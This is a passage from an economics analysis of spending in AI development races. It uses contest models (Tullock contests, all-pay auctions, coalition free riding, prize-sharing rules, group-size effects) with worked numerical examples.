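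| 100 and 25 | 20 | 15.6 |
| 100 and 10 | 9.1 | 5.5 |

Spending falls in both contests as the rivals' stakes become more unequal, but it falls much faster in the all-pay auction. When B's stake is below about 41% of A's, the rivals spend less in the all-pay auction than in the Tullock contest. A decisive race therefore leads to very high spending when the stakes are nearly equal, but little spending when one side's stake is much larger.

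Adding weak rivals does not necessarily change this. If A has a stake of 100 and two challengers each have a stake of 50, the all-pay auction has many equilibria. Average spending is 37.5 if one challenger always stays out and 36.2 if both challengers follow the same strategy.

Baye and colleagues note that a difference in stakes can also represent a difference in ability. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to both developers, but B must spend two dollars to achieve what A achieves with one. B then competes as hard as if its stake were 50, but it pays twice as much for that effort. Together the developers spend 44.4 in the basic Tullock contest and an average of 50 in the all-pay auction. A developer with less efficient engineering can therefore waste more money than one that cares less about winning.

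### When rivals can see each other's spending

So far the rivals have chosen their spending without seeing each other's. Suppose instead that A spends first and B sees the amount before responding. With equal stakes of 100 and the basic Tullock rule, if A spends x, B's best reply is to spend 10√x − x, which brings the total to 10√x. A's chance of winning is √x/10, and its expected gain is 10√x − x. This gain is highest at x = 25, so both developers spend 25, as before. Small changes in A's spending around 25 hardly change B's reply, so A gains nothing from going first.

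With unequal stakes the order matters, as Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, notes. The results for stakes of 100 and 50 are these:

| Who spends first | A spends | B spends | Total | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| A, with a stake of 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B, with a stake of 50 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 25 | 56.25 | 6.25 |

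If A goes first, it spends enough to make any reply by B unprofitable. If B, the weaker developer, goes first, it spends little, and A then has less reason to spend heavily. Both prefer B going first to choosing at the same time, so both would gain if B could announce a modest budget and reliably keep to it.

In Hinnosaar's model, three or more equal rivals always spend more in total when they can see earlier spending. Three rivals who choose at the same time spend 66.7. If they choose one after another, each seeing what came before, they spend 78.9. The earlier rivals spend more to discourage those who follow, but the followers cut back by less than the increase. The first rival does better than the later ones but keeps only 9.6, compared with 11.1 when all three choose at the same time. Five rivals who choose in turn spend more in total than 24 who choose at the same time.

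This result suggests that publishing spending forecasts could encourage AI firms to spend more. In the model, however, each rival chooses only once, in a fixed order. Firms that revise their plans several times a year cannot discourage a rival so easily, because the rival may expect those plans to change.

A race can also be a war of attrition, in which each side keeps spending until one gives up, so the winner spends only as much as its last opponent. Hillman and Samet report that equal rivals again together spend the prize's full value on average. But in a war of attrition, one rival alone can spend more than the prize is worth, which never happens in an all-pay auction.

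### Races with many rounds

Developers compete over successive generations of models, so a single contest describes the race only roughly at best. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* analyses two rivals who fight a series of battles, spending separately on each, until one meets the condition for winning the prize.

In a best-of-three series with a prize of 100 and the basic Tullock rule in each battle, a third battle is the same as the basic contest, so each rival expects to keep 25 from it. If A won the first battle, winning the second would give it 100 instead of a third battle worth 25, so its stake in the second is 75. B's stake is 25, because winning would only take it to the third battle. By the formula for unequal stakes, they spend a total of 18.75 on the second battle, and A wins it three times in four.

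In the first battle, each rival has a stake of 65.6 and together they spend 32.8. The second battle adds 18.8, and a third, needed one time in four, adds 12.5 on average, for a total of about 64. This is more than the 50 they would spend on a single contest, but well short of the prize. Economists attribute the shortfall to the discouragement effect, in which B has little reason to fight hard after one loss, so A can win without spending much.

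Average spending stays below the prize even in a very long best-of series, and the gap does not shrink to zero as the series gets longer. The same is true of a tug-of-war, in which the winner must get a certain number of victories ahead. In both cases the order of past wins does not matter, so a lucky early win keeps its value until the end.

Rivals spend nearly the whole prize only when leads are fragile. Exactly, this means that each rival will almost certainly reach a position, before the contest ends, where it expects to gain almost nothing from continuing. Its expected gain at the start must then also be small. If the expected gain in that position is at most 1% of the prize, and the chance that both rivals reach such a position is at least 99%, total spending exceeds 96% of the prize.

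The paper applies this to a technology whose leader can be overtaken. In each round, a change in the technology may reopen the competition, though the current leader has a strong advantage. Whoever leads after the last round wins the prize. Suppose every round reopens the competition and the challenger must win two basic Tullock battles before the leader wins one. If the prize is worth 100, the rivals in the model spend a total of 65 over three rounds and almost 91 over very many. If the challenger must instead win three battles, total spending approaches 99.8 as the number of rounds grows, but it is only about 45 over 20 rounds because the leader rarely loses its position.

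Two rivals therefore spend nearly the whole prize only when the race is long and leads are fragile. The paper's examples of fragile leads include Nokia and Kodak, whose advantages in older phones and film counted for much less once smartphones and digital cameras arrived. AI would resemble these cases if new methods regularly made existing models and skills obsolete. If the leading developer's models instead help it build better ones, its advantage accumulates, and rivals may become discouraged long before the race ends.

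### Is the race to general AI an all-pay auction?

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race to build AI with human-level ability in all fields as a winner-takes-all "all-pay contest". The name refers to the fact that everyone pays, and the highest spender does not win for certain. If a team spends x and its rival y, the team's chance of winning is

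a · x/(b + x + y).

Here a is the highest chance that the team's technology allows, and b represents the difficulty of the research. If a is 1 and b is 0, this is the basic Tullock rule.

Their main result, that only the most competitive team invests, depends on an unusual assumption. Each team maximizes its chance of winning, as long as it expects to at least break even, whereas the developers in the basic contest maximize their expected gain.

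For instance, suppose the prize is 100, b is 10 for both teams, and a is 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. A keeps spending until its costs equal its expected prize money. This happens at 70, where it has a 70% chance of winning. B would lose money on anything it spent, so it stays out. A therefore spends its entire expected prize even though it has no active rival. But if A maximized its profit while B still maximized its chance of winning, A would spend only 8.75 and B 51.25.

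In Naudé and Dimitri's model, only one team invests unless the teams are exactly equally competitive or pursue different goals. This does not fit the industry of 2026, in which several firms are investing heavily, although much of their spending serves existing customers. Naudé and Dimitri themselves counted about half a dozen serious contenders.

One proposal is a tax on the winner that would be higher for more dangerous AI. In the example, A would stop investing if it expected to lose more than 87.5% of the prize to the tax. By making winning worth less, the tax can reduce spending without any limit on budgets, but a government would have to judge the danger correctly and collect the tax from a very powerful winner.

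A true all-pay auction would require the highest spender always to win, which is implausible when research is uncertain. The prediction that two equal rivals use up the whole prize also needs the following premises:

- only one side wins;
- second place is worth nothing;
- both sides know the stakes;
- neither side runs out of money.

Naudé and Dimitri cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument for a single winner, which is that the first general AI could prevent any other from emerging. In the present market, several firms can profit from AI at once, as the fast growth of cloud revenue at Google, Microsoft and Amazon shows, but this is weak evidence about a future system with far greater abilities. Hillman and Samet limit their result to prizes that one contender takes whole. If spending determines market shares instead, the basic Tullock contest, which predicts lower spending, is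 the better model.

Second place probably has considerable value too, since a runner-up can still sell its model and rent out its chips. If the winner of an all-pay auction receives 100 and the loser 40, two equal rivals have a stake of 60, and together they spend only that much on average. Naudé and Dimitri find instead that a second prize raises investment, because a team in their model must invest to have any chance of winning it. In the all-pay auction, the loser receives its 40 even if it spent nothing. Revenue from a runner-up's own model resembles Naudé and Dimitri's second prize, while free access to the winner's technology would lower the stake.

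Nobody knows what leadership in AI is worth, so the assumption that stakes are known is doubtful too. Amann and Leininger (1996) consider this assumption a serious restriction in most applications of the all-pay auction. Suppose each of two developers has a stake that only it knows, with every value between 0 and 100 equally likely. In equilibrium, a developer with a stake of v spends v²/200, so one with a stake of 80 spends 32 and wins 80% of the time. Total spending averages 33.3, which is half of the winner's average stake of 66.7. Uncertainty does not always save money, however, because if both developers overestimate the prize, they can easily spend more than it turns out to be worth.

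Budget limits reduce total spending most when they are unequal. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each of two developers, A and B. If neither can spend more than 20, both spend the full 20, for a total of 40, because an even chance of winning is worth 50. If only B has this limit, A can secure the prize by spending just over 20, and average total spending falls to about 20.

The largest firms already invest about as much as their operations bring in, though they can still borrow or sell shares. Smaller developers depend much more on outside investors. If those investors withdraw, the smaller developers have to spend less, and their richer rivals can then spend less and still stay ahead.

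## How members share costs and gains inside a coalition

A unitary coalition counts the gains of all its members when it decides how much to spend. Few real coalitions work this way. An AI developer, its chip supplier and its cloud provider have separate budgets and shareholders, and each decides for itself how much to contribute. Total spending then depends on what each member gets if the coalition wins, and on whether members that contribute more also get more.

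To isolate the effects of sharing costs and gains, we assume that the two coalitions have the same number of members, that nobody joins or leaves, and that the losing coalition gets nothing. A coalition's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as in the basic Tullock contest.

### When every member enjoys the whole prize

A coalition does not have to divide every prize it wins. If a country's lead in AI protects its firms against foreign cyberattacks, one firm's protection takes nothing away from another's. Economists call such a prize a group-specific public good: all members of the winning coalition enjoy it in full, however much they contributed. Research on coalitions that compete for such prizes began with *Rent-seeking for pure public goods* (Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg, 1990).

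In the simplest version, each coalition has m members and winning is worth v to every one of them. Coalition A spends X in total and coalition B spends Y. A member of A that pays x of its coalition's total expects to gain

v · X/(X + Y) − x.

One more unit from this member costs it one unit and raises the coalition's chance of winning by Y/(X + Y)². The member therefore stops adding money when

v · Y/(X + Y)² = 1.

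Members of B face the same condition with X and Y swapped, so the two coalitions spend the same amount. Setting Y = X reduces the condition to v/(4X) = 1, so each coalition spends v/4 and together they spend v/2.

The coalition's total spending does not depend on how many members it has. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2010), in *Group Contests with Complementarities in Efforts*, confirm this with a more general model. In that model, equal members who behave alike each spend v/(4m), so the m members together again spend v/4.

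A unitary coalition would instead weigh its spending against the combined gain of mv, and would spend a quarter of that. If winning is worth 100 to each member, the totals for both coalitions are these:

| Members in each coalition | Each member spends, choosing separately | Total with separate choices | Total with unitary coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 50 | 150 |
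| 10 | 2.5 | 50 | 500 |

When members choose their spending separately, the coalition's total depends on one member's stake and not on its partners' gains. In a coalition of three, the last unit a member spends brings one unit of expected gain to that member and one to each of its two partners, so the coalition as a whole would gain by spending more.

The split of contributions within the coalition is undetermined. The members might contribute 8.3 each, or one of them might contribute 25 and the others nothing. If one member contributes one unit more, the others do best to reduce their combined contribution by one unit.

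This exact offset depends on the assumption that money is always worth the same to the member who spends it. Riaz, Shogren and Johnson (1995), in *A general model of rent seeking for public goods*, let members also care about what else they could buy. Members still free ride, but each cuts its spending by less than the others add, and the coalition's total rises with both membership and wealth. For instance, suppose that a member that has already spent x sacrifices x/25 by spending one more unit, so each further unit is harder to spare. If the prize is worth 100 to each member, a single member spends 25. Four members spend 12.5 each, or 50 in total, so four times as many members only double the coalition's spending.

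### The member with the most at stake

Members rarely value victory equally. Suppose two coalitions each have three members, with stakes of 60, 30 and 10. The condition for spending, v · Y/(X + Y)² = 1, cannot hold for all three values of v at once. If a coalition spent just enough to satisfy the member with a stake of 30, the member with a stake of 60 would still want to spend more. Once that member has spent as much as it wants, the others have no reason to contribute.

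Baik (2001), in *Effort Levels in Contests*, first published in 1993, analysed contests of this kind. Lee and Song, in *Optimal Group Contest*, describe his result as extreme free riding, because only the members who value the prize most spend anything. In the example, each coalition spends a quarter of 60:

| Member's stake | Gain from one more unit | Spends | Expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
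| 60 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0 | 5 |

The two coalitions spend 30 in total, whereas they would spend 50 if each acted as a single player with its members' combined stake of 100. The member with the largest stake ends up no better off than the member with half that stake. The economist Mancur Olson called this kind of outcome the exploitation of the great by the small.

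Budget limits can spread the cost among members. If the leading member of each coalition can spend at most 10, each coalition spends only 10, because the next member wants its coalition to spend no more than 7.5, a quarter of that member's own stake. If the limit is 5, the next member adds 2.5. A member with a smaller stake contributes only when those with larger stakes have run out of money. The limit also benefits the leading members. With a limit of 5 on both sides, each still wins half the time but pays only 5, so it keeps 25 on average, compared with 15 without a limit.

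An AI developer may depend entirely on the race but have little cash, while its cloud provider has plenty of cash and many other businesses. In that case, the model predicts that the developer spends everything it can, and that the provider adds money only if the total is still too low for its own purposes. The prediction is less extreme if each additional unit of spending is harder to spare or achieves less. Kolmar and Rommeswinkel report that Gil Epstein and Yosef Mealem found that every member contributes when returns diminish.

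A coalition may contain members who would lose from its victory. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, give the example of regions competing for an airport, which would bring jobs to some residents and only noise to others. In AI, a cloud company might host a developer's models while selling models of its own. In Baik and Lee's model, such members can obstruct their own coalition. They find that only one member of each coalition spends, either the one with the most to gain or the one with the most to lose.

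In the example, suppose that one unit of obstruction cancels one unit of support. An opponent inside the coalition could then cancel the coalition's whole effort by spending 15. Since the coalition would otherwise win only half the time, this is worthwhile only if the opponent would lose more than 30 from a victory.

### Chips, power and researchers

So far we have assumed that one member's money can perfectly replace another's. But chips, electricity and researchers are complements, so each is worth more when there is enough of the others. This might discourage free riding, because a chip maker cannot leave the work to the power company. Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1983 that free riding becomes less of a problem in the extreme case where the smallest input determines the result.

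Kolmar and Rommeswinkel tested this idea with a formula for the coalition's effective effort. For two members who spend x₁ and x₂, it is

(x₁ˢ + x₂ˢ)^(1/s).

When s is 1, the members' contributions are added together. The lower s is, the harder it is for one member's contribution to replace another's. If the coalitions are the same size and all members have the same stake, s has no effect on spending.

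When the coalitions are evenly matched, 1% more effort raises a coalition's chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point. Effort rises by 1% if all three members spend 1% more, but by only a third of 1% if one member does, whether or not the members' inputs replace each other easily. Each member therefore gets a third of the usual effect from its own increase, and again spends v/12.

The degree of complementarity does matter when stakes differ. The following figures come from their formula for coalitions of two members with stakes of 60 and 30:

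| How well one input replaces the other | Member with stake 60 spends | Member with stake 30 spends | Total of both coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (s = 1) | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Fairly well (s = 1/2) | 10 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Poorly (s = −1) | 6.2 | 4.4 | 21.2 |
| Hardly at all (s far below zero) | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Unitary coalitions would spend 45 in every row. When inputs are complementary, members contribute more equally, but the total falls because the member with the larger stake can no longer make up for the one with the smaller stake. *Contests with group-specific public goods and complementarities in efforts*, the later published version of this work, adds that a coalition with unequal stakes becomes less likely to win as its inputs become more complementary.

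In Hirshleifer's extreme case, only the smallest contribution counts. Suppose each coalition has three members, each with a stake of 33.3. No member gains by spending more than its partners, but any member that spends less reduces the whole coalition's effort. The members can therefore settle at any equal contribution up to 8.3. At 8.3, each coalition spends 25, as much as a unitary coalition would, and total spending is 50.

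Lee (2012) shows that such contests have many equilibria, but only one in which no set of members would want to change its plans together. In this example, that equilibrium has the highest spending and no free riding. This result holds only when inputs cannot replace each other at all. For any other value of s, even one far below zero, the total for these coalitions is 16.7.

AI developers can probably substitute one input for another to some extent. A chip is useless without electricity, but a developer short of power can buy more efficient chips, and good researchers can find ways to train a model with fewer chips. More importantly, developers usually buy these inputs. A power company that sells electricity at a profitable price delivers it regardless of who wins the race. Free riding is therefore a problem mainly for contributions that no contract pays for, such as shared research or a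 supplier's decision to expand before it has firm orders.

### When only the best effort counts

A country's lead in AI may depend on its best model, however much its other developers have spent. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, study contests in which only the highest effort within each coalition counts. They mention research joint ventures, where one member's high-quality innovation can make the others' obsolete, and patent pools that compete to set an industry standard.

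In equilibrium, at most one member of each coalition spends anything, because any effort below the coalition's highest costs money and achieves nothing. The member who spends need not be the one with the largest stake. For example, if each coalition has one member with a stake of 60 and one with a stake of 30, there is an equilibrium in which the two members with stakes of 60 each spend 15, for a total of 30. In another, the two members with stakes of 30 each spend 7.5, for a total of 15.

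When only the member with the smaller stake spends, the member with the larger stake pays nothing and expects to gain 30. It could improve the coalition's odds only by outspending its partner and paying for the whole effort itself. It would then do best to spend 13.7 for a 65% chance of winning, but its expected gain would fall to 25.1, so it is better off relying on its partner. Which equilibrium occurs depends on the members' expectations, and Chowdhury and colleagues find that total spending is highest when the members with the largest stakes are the active ones.

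The model assumes that the highest effort always produces the coalition's best result. In AI research, a cheaper attempt can succeed where an expensive one fails, so several members may have reason to try. For three equal members with a stake of 33.3, the model again gives a total of 16.7, but uncertainty about whose attempt will work could raise that total.

### Dividing a fixed prize

Unlike protection against cyberattacks, market share and government contracts have to be divided among the members of the winning coalition, and the rule for dividing them strongly affects how much members spend. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each coalition has three members.

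If the winners split the prize equally, each has a stake of 33.3. Their situation is otherwise the same as with a public good, so each coalition spends a quarter of 33.3, or 8.3, for a total of 16.7. Two unitary coalitions would each have a stake of 100 and spend 25, for a total of 50.

The winners could also divide the prize in proportion to what each member contributed. A member that pays x out of its coalition's total X then gets the fraction x/X of the prize if the coalition wins. Its expected gain is

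100 · X/(X + Y) · x/X − x = 100 · x/(X + Y) − x.

The coalition's own total cancels out of the numerator, so each member is in the same position as if all six were competing individually. For six equal rivals, the formula V(n − 1)/n gives total spending of 83.3. Each member spends 13.9 and expects to keep only 2.8.

Rewarding contributions thus removes free riding, but it leads members to spend more than is best for the coalition. A member that spends more improves its coalition's chance of winning and also takes a larger share of the prize from its partners. That larger share motivates the member to spend, although the coalition as a whole gains nothing from it. Nitzan and Ueda, in *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, trace this point to Amartya Sen, who showed in 1966 that producer cooperatives that pay according to effort can induce too much effort.

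Nitzan (1991), in *Collective Rent Dissipation*, introduced a rule that lies between the two. The members divide a fraction a of the prize according to contributions and the rest equally. For three members a side, working through the same steps gives a total of

16.7 + 66.7a.

When a is one half, total spending is 50, the same as for unitary coalitions. This holds for any number of members, as long as the coalitions are the same size. A coalition that can measure members' contributions and pay out half the prize according to them can therefore behave like a single actor without a central authority.

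Many prizes are partly public and partly divided. Nitzan and Ueda give the example of a research race that brings the winners prestige, which they all enjoy, and profit, which they share. Suppose victory gives each of three members prestige worth 20, plus a profit of 40 to share, so the combined value is again 100. If the members split the profit equally, total spending is 16.7, as before. If they divide it by contributions, total spending is 43.3 rather than 83.3, because spending more brings a member a larger part of the profit but no more prestige.

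### Which rule would a coalition choose?

Both coalitions would be better off if each split the prize equally among its members, since each member would then expect to keep 13.9. But a coalition that chooses its rule for its own benefit has reason to reward contributions. *Prize-sharing rules in collective rent-seeking* (Flamand and Troumpounis, 2015) surveys research on this choice, both when rivals can see the rule and when they cannot.

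A sharing rule works as a commitment when rivals can see it. Suppose both coalitions divide half the prize according to contributions, so that each spends 25 and its members expect a combined gain of 25. If A announces that it will divide the whole prize this way, its members have such strong reasons to spend that B's members spend nothing. A spends 66.7, wins for certain and keeps 33.3. B's best reply is to adopt the same rule, and then each coalition spends 41.7 and keeps 8.3. *Endogenous sharing rules in collective-group rent-seeking* likewise finds that two coalitions of equal size both choose to reward contributions alone, and that total spending is then as high as if all the members competed individually.

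Nitzan and Ueda consider it more realistic that outsiders cannot observe the rule, since members could secretly change an announced one. A coalition then cannot deter its rival through its choice of rule, so it takes the rival's spending as given and picks the rule that is best for its own members. In the example, both coalitions divide half the prize by contributions, and total spending is 50. Secrecy about internal contracts can therefore save both sides money. AI firms announce many of their partnerships but rarely publish the full terms, so they fall somewhere between these two cases.

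### When the winners fight over the prize

If coalition members do not agree beforehand on how to divide the prize, they may fight over it after they win. Katz and Tokatlidu (1996) model a contest between coalitions followed by another among the winning coalition's members in *Group competition for rents*. Countries that jointly win a technological race could then compete for control of the technology, and firms could sue each other over patents.

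If the three members of the winning coalition fight over a prize of 100 under the basic Tullock rule, each spends 22.2, for a total of 66.7, and expects a net gain of 11.1. Winning the race is therefore worth only 11.1 to each member, rather than the 33.3 from an equal split. The two coalitions together spend half of that 11.1, or 5.6, on beating each other, which brings total spending to 72.2.

Coalitions spend little fighting each other when their members expect to fight over the winnings, but the winners then spend much more among themselves than was saved. *On the Relative Sequencing of Internal and External Rent-Seeking Contests* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2024) examines what happens if the fights occur in a different order. It opens with China in the 1930s, where Chiang Kai-shek fought the Communists before resisting Japan, and the two Chinese sides later suspended their conflict to fight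 Japan together.

If members compete for their shares while the coalitions compete for the prize, they no longer expect a costly fight after victory. Winning is worth 33.3 to each member, so the coalitions spend 16.7 on beating each other. They also spend 66.7 on their internal contests, half of it in the coalition that loses, for a total of 83.3.

If each coalition first holds a contest to choose a champion, the two champions then compete as single developers would and together spend 50. Each champion expects to keep 25 after its own spending, so the three members of each coalition together spend 16.7 competing to become champion. The two internal contests add 33.3, which brings the total to 83.3 again. The following table compares all these arrangements for a prize of 100 and three members per coalition.

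| How the members share | Spent on beating the other coalition | Spent on beating partners | Total | Each member expects to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, separate choices | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 13.9 |
| Unitary coalitions | 50 | 0 | 50 | 8.3 |
| Winners fight afterwards | 5.6 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 4.6 |
| Members fight during the race | 16.7 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 2.8 |
| Members first choose a champion | 50 | 33.3 | 83.3 | 2.8 |
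| Shares follow contributions | 83.3, which also settles the shares | | 83.3 | 2.8 |

Everyone does better if both coalitions postpone their internal fights until after the race, but Dasgupta and Gupta show that this arrangement is unstable. If A's members fight over their shares during the race while B's postpone their fight, A's members have three times as much to gain from victory, and A wins three times in four. Each of A's members then expects to keep 6.3, compared with 4.6 when both coalitions postpone. Each of B's members expects 2.1, but would expect 2.8 if they also fought during the race. So when each coalition's leader independently chooses when to hold the internal fight, both choose to hold it during the race.

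### Free riding reduces spending between coalitions

Managers and governments usually treat free riding as a defect, and for a single coalition it is one. In a contest over a fixed prize, however, it also reduces what rivals spend to offset each other's spending. Nitzan's analysis focused on this possible advantage. With an equal split, free riding keeps total spending at 16.7, and removing it from both coalitions raises the total to 50 without changing anyone's chance of winning.

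Neither coalition can be expected to tolerate free riding for that reason. Suppose A's members act as one, while B's three members still choose separately and split the prize equally. A then has a stake of 100, while each member of B has a stake of 33.3. A spends 18.75 and B spends 6.25 in total, so A wins three times in four. The table gives each coalition's combined expected gain, with A's first.

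| | B's members choose separately | B acts as one |
|---|---|---|
| **A's members choose separately** | 41.7 and 41.7 | 18.8 and 56.3 |
| **A acts as one** | 56.3 and 18.8 | 25 and 25 |

Each coalition does better if its members coordinate, whatever the other coalition does, but both are worse off when both coordinate than when neither does. Two developers face the same prisoner's dilemma when they set their budgets. A government that helps its AI firms work together may therefore gain an advantage at first, but lose it and pay more once the other side does the same.

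Disunity within coalitions can lower or raise total spending, depending on what the members disagree about. Members who each hope that someone else will pay reduce the total, while members who try to take a larger share from each other raise it above what unitary coalitions would spend. In the second case, better coordination reduces waste because a unitary coalition has no reason to spend money competing with itself.

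### One national project or several firms

The effect on spending of replacing a country's competing AI firms with one national project depends on how the firms would share the gains. Imagine two countries, each with three firms that would together gain 100 if their country led in AI. If the firms shared this gain equally because it came from something like technical standards that favour all of them, the six firms would spend 16.7 in total. Two national projects that acted for the firms' combined benefit would spend 50 in total, three times as much.

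If each firm's gain instead depended on its own contribution, for instance because the firm with the most computing power attracted the most customers, the firms would spend 83.3. Two national projects would still spend 50, so centralization would save 33.3. Under Nitzan's mixed rule, the two arrangements cost the same if half of the gain depends on a firm's own contribution.

American firms' behavior in 2026 looks more like the case in which centralization saves money. Several firms are investing heavily at once, as we would expect if they were competing for their own customers and profits. If they cared mainly about their country's lead, the others would have a reason to cut back if one firm spent more, and the firm with the largest stake might well pay for everything. This evidence is not conclusive, because growing customer demand would lead them to invest anyway.

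When only one country centralizes, the outcome depends just as much on how the other country's firms are rewarded. The national project wins three times in four against three firms that split the gain equally and choose their spending separately. If the firms' gains instead follow their contributions, the project is one of four equal contestants. Each spends 18.75, for a total of 75, and the project wins one time in four. A government that gives up internal competition could save money but lose the race, unless its project achieves more per dollar than its own firms did.

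A national project may well achieve more per dollar, because its researchers don't have to repeat each other's failed experiments. But if both countries made this improvement, each project would still spend 25 and would get more research for it. Their odds of winning depend only on the ratio between their efforts, and that ratio stays the same when both get twice as much research for their money.

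Governments may also care about more than the firms' profits. If two governments each valued victory at 300 because they counted the military advantage and the benefits to their citizens, their projects would spend 150. Separate firms would ignore most of these additional gains unless the government paid them to do otherwise. Centralization could therefore increase spending even if it ended wasteful competition among a country's firms.

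All these comparisons assume that spending is useful only for winning. Free riding can discourage useful spending as well as wasteful spending, and it may discourage the most useful spending first. A firm will readily buy chips that bring it customers of its own, but it has less reason to pay for a power line or test facility that its partners can use for free.

Free riding can leave society worse off if the spending it prevents would have benefited customers. When free riding cuts total spending from 50 to 16.7, the rivals save 33.3. If each unit of spending gave customers half a unit of benefit, they would lose 16.7 and society would still gain the same amount. If each unit gave customers 1.2 units of benefit, they would lose 40 and society would be 6.7 worse off.

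When the structure of a contest can be chosen and effort is productive, as it may be in science, Dasgupta and Gupta favour letting teams compete inside each institution for the right to represent it, because this leads to the most effort. If effort is wasteful, as in lobbying over the site of a public project, they favour settling the contest between coalitions first. AI spending is partly productive and partly wasteful, so a government would need to know how much of it benefits people outside the race to choose between these structures.

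## How unequal coalition sizes affect spending

So far we have assumed that the rival coalitions have the same number of members. Unequal size can mean that one coalition has more members, more money in total, or a lower cost for each unit of progress. Ten start-ups outnumber one large firm, but they may have less money between them and pay more for the same chips. Each of these differences affects spending in its own way. We still assume that membership is fixed and that the losing coalition gets nothing.

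### Three developers against one

Four equally skilled developers could form two pairs, or three of them could form a coalition against the fourth. The table compares these arrangements under the basic Tullock rule. The two pairs always have equal chances of winning.

| Prize | How members decide | Total, three against one | Trio's chance | Total, two against two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 100 to every winning member | Separately | 50 | 50% | 50 |
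| Worth 100 to every winning member | As a unitary coalition | 75 | 75% | 100 |
| 100, split equally | Separately | 25 | 25% | 25 |
| 100, split equally | As a unitary coalition | 50 | 50% | 50 |

When each member of a coalition gets the full benefit of the prize and decides separately how much to spend, the coalition's total spending depends on one member's stake. Each developer's stake is 100, so the trio spends 25 in total and the lone developer also spends 25. If the trio acts as one, its stake is 300, while the lone developer's is still 100. Total spending by both sides is then 75, less than the 100 that two pairs would spend if each acted as one, because the lone developer has little reason to compete with a much stronger opponent.

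When members split the prize and decide separately how much to spend, the larger coalition is at a disadvantage. Each member of the trio gains only 33.3 from winning, so the trio spends 6.25 and the lone developer spends 18.75. After spending, the lone developer expects to keep 56.3, and each member of the trio 6.3. Total spending is 100 divided by the total number of developers, so it is 25 however the four divide into two coalitions.

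Unequal numbers also make free riding worse for society. If every member enjoys the whole prize, victory is worth 300 in total when the trio wins and 100 when the lone developer does. When members decide separately, the odds are even and the expected value is 200, or 150 after spending. Unitary coalitions spend 25 more in total, but the trio then wins three times in four, so the expected value rises to 250, or 175 after spending. Between two pairs, victory is worth 200 whoever wins, so free riding only saves money.

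The table does not include the coalitions' total resources. A very rich coalition and a moderately rich one spend the same amount on the same prize, as long as neither runs short and each further dollar costs the same. But if two unitary coalitions compete for a prize of 100 and one cannot spend more than 10, the other does best to spend 21.6, which gives it a 68% chance of winning. Total spending is then 31.6, compared with 50 without the limit.

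### Olson's group-size paradox

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) quotes this conclusion and a similar argument by Vilfredo Pareto about trade protection. Pareto argued that if a measure costs a thousand people one franc each and gives one person a thousand francs, that person will fight hard for it and the others will hardly resist.

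Members of a larger coalition are more tempted to free ride, and each gets a smaller share if the winners have to divide the prize.

A coalition can spend far less than would be best for it as a whole and still be as likely to win as a smaller rival. When three developers compete against a lone developer who spends 25, and winning is worth 100 to every member, the three would together do best to spend 61.6. They spend only 25 in total, but this is enough for even odds. The three are less likely to win than the lone developer only when they split the prize.

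Many economists therefore concluded that Olson was right about divided prizes and wrong about public ones. Esteban and Ray doubt that this is the full explanation. Rulers have long tried to divide their opponents, which would make little sense if small coalitions were usually more effective. People who want public money also tend to form broad lobbies, even though narrower lobbies would leave more for each member. These observations are informal, but they led Esteban and Ray to question an assumption about costs.

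### Why rising marginal costs help the larger coalition

The table assumes a constant cost per dollar. That cost could instead rise with spending, as in the earlier example, where a member that has already spent x sacrifices x/25 by spending one more. Its total sacrifice is then x²/50, a quadratic cost.

Because the prize is divided, each member of the trio still gains only a third as much from winning as the lone developer does. But if each member spends a third as much, its last unit also costs it only a third as much. The trio therefore matches the lone developer's 25, with each member spending about 8.3, and each side is equally likely to win.

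To find the odds for other prizes, let S be total spending, p a coalition's chance of winning, m its number of members and w what each gains from victory. One more unit of spending brings a member (1 − p)w/S. Each member spends pS/m, so that unit costs it pS/(25m). Setting the two equal gives

p/(1 − p) = 25mw/S².

The rival coalition's odds are (1 − p)/p, and they follow the same formula with the rival's own m and w. Dividing one equation by the other shows that the square of the trio's odds equals the trio's mw divided by the lone developer's. If the prize is divided, mw is 100 for both sides, so the odds are even. If winning is worth 100 to every member, mw is 300 for the trio and 100 for the lone developer, so the trio's odds are √3 to 1, a chance of about 63%.

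Esteban and Ray's general result depends on the elasticity of marginal cost, which is the percentage by which the cost of one more unit rises when a member's spending rises by 1%. Quadratic costs have an elasticity of 1. The trio's chances are as follows:

| Elasticity of marginal cost | Prize of 100, split equally | Worth 100 to every member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant cost per unit) | 25% | 50% |
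| 0.5 | 41% | 59% |
| 1 (quadratic cost) | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 59% | 68% |

Above an elasticity of 1, a larger coalition is always more likely to win, even if its members divide the whole prize. At lower elasticities, it is more likely to win only if the prize is partly public. With an elasticity of 0.5, the trio has even odds if every winner gets a benefit of 37 in full and the winners split another 63.

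A better chance of winning does not necessarily leave a coalition's members better off. When costs are quadratic and the prize is divided, the lone developer expects to keep 37.5 after its sacrifice, while each member of the trio expects to keep 15.3. Esteban and Ray prove that members of the larger coalition always do worse than members of the smaller one when the prize is entirely divided, and better when it is entirely public.

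Rising costs also make spending a less reliable measure of loss. With a divided prize, the trio and the lone developer spend 50 in total, the same as two pairs. But the sacrifice is 16.7 in the uneven contest and 12.5 between the pairs, because the lone developer has no partner to share the most expensive part of its effort.

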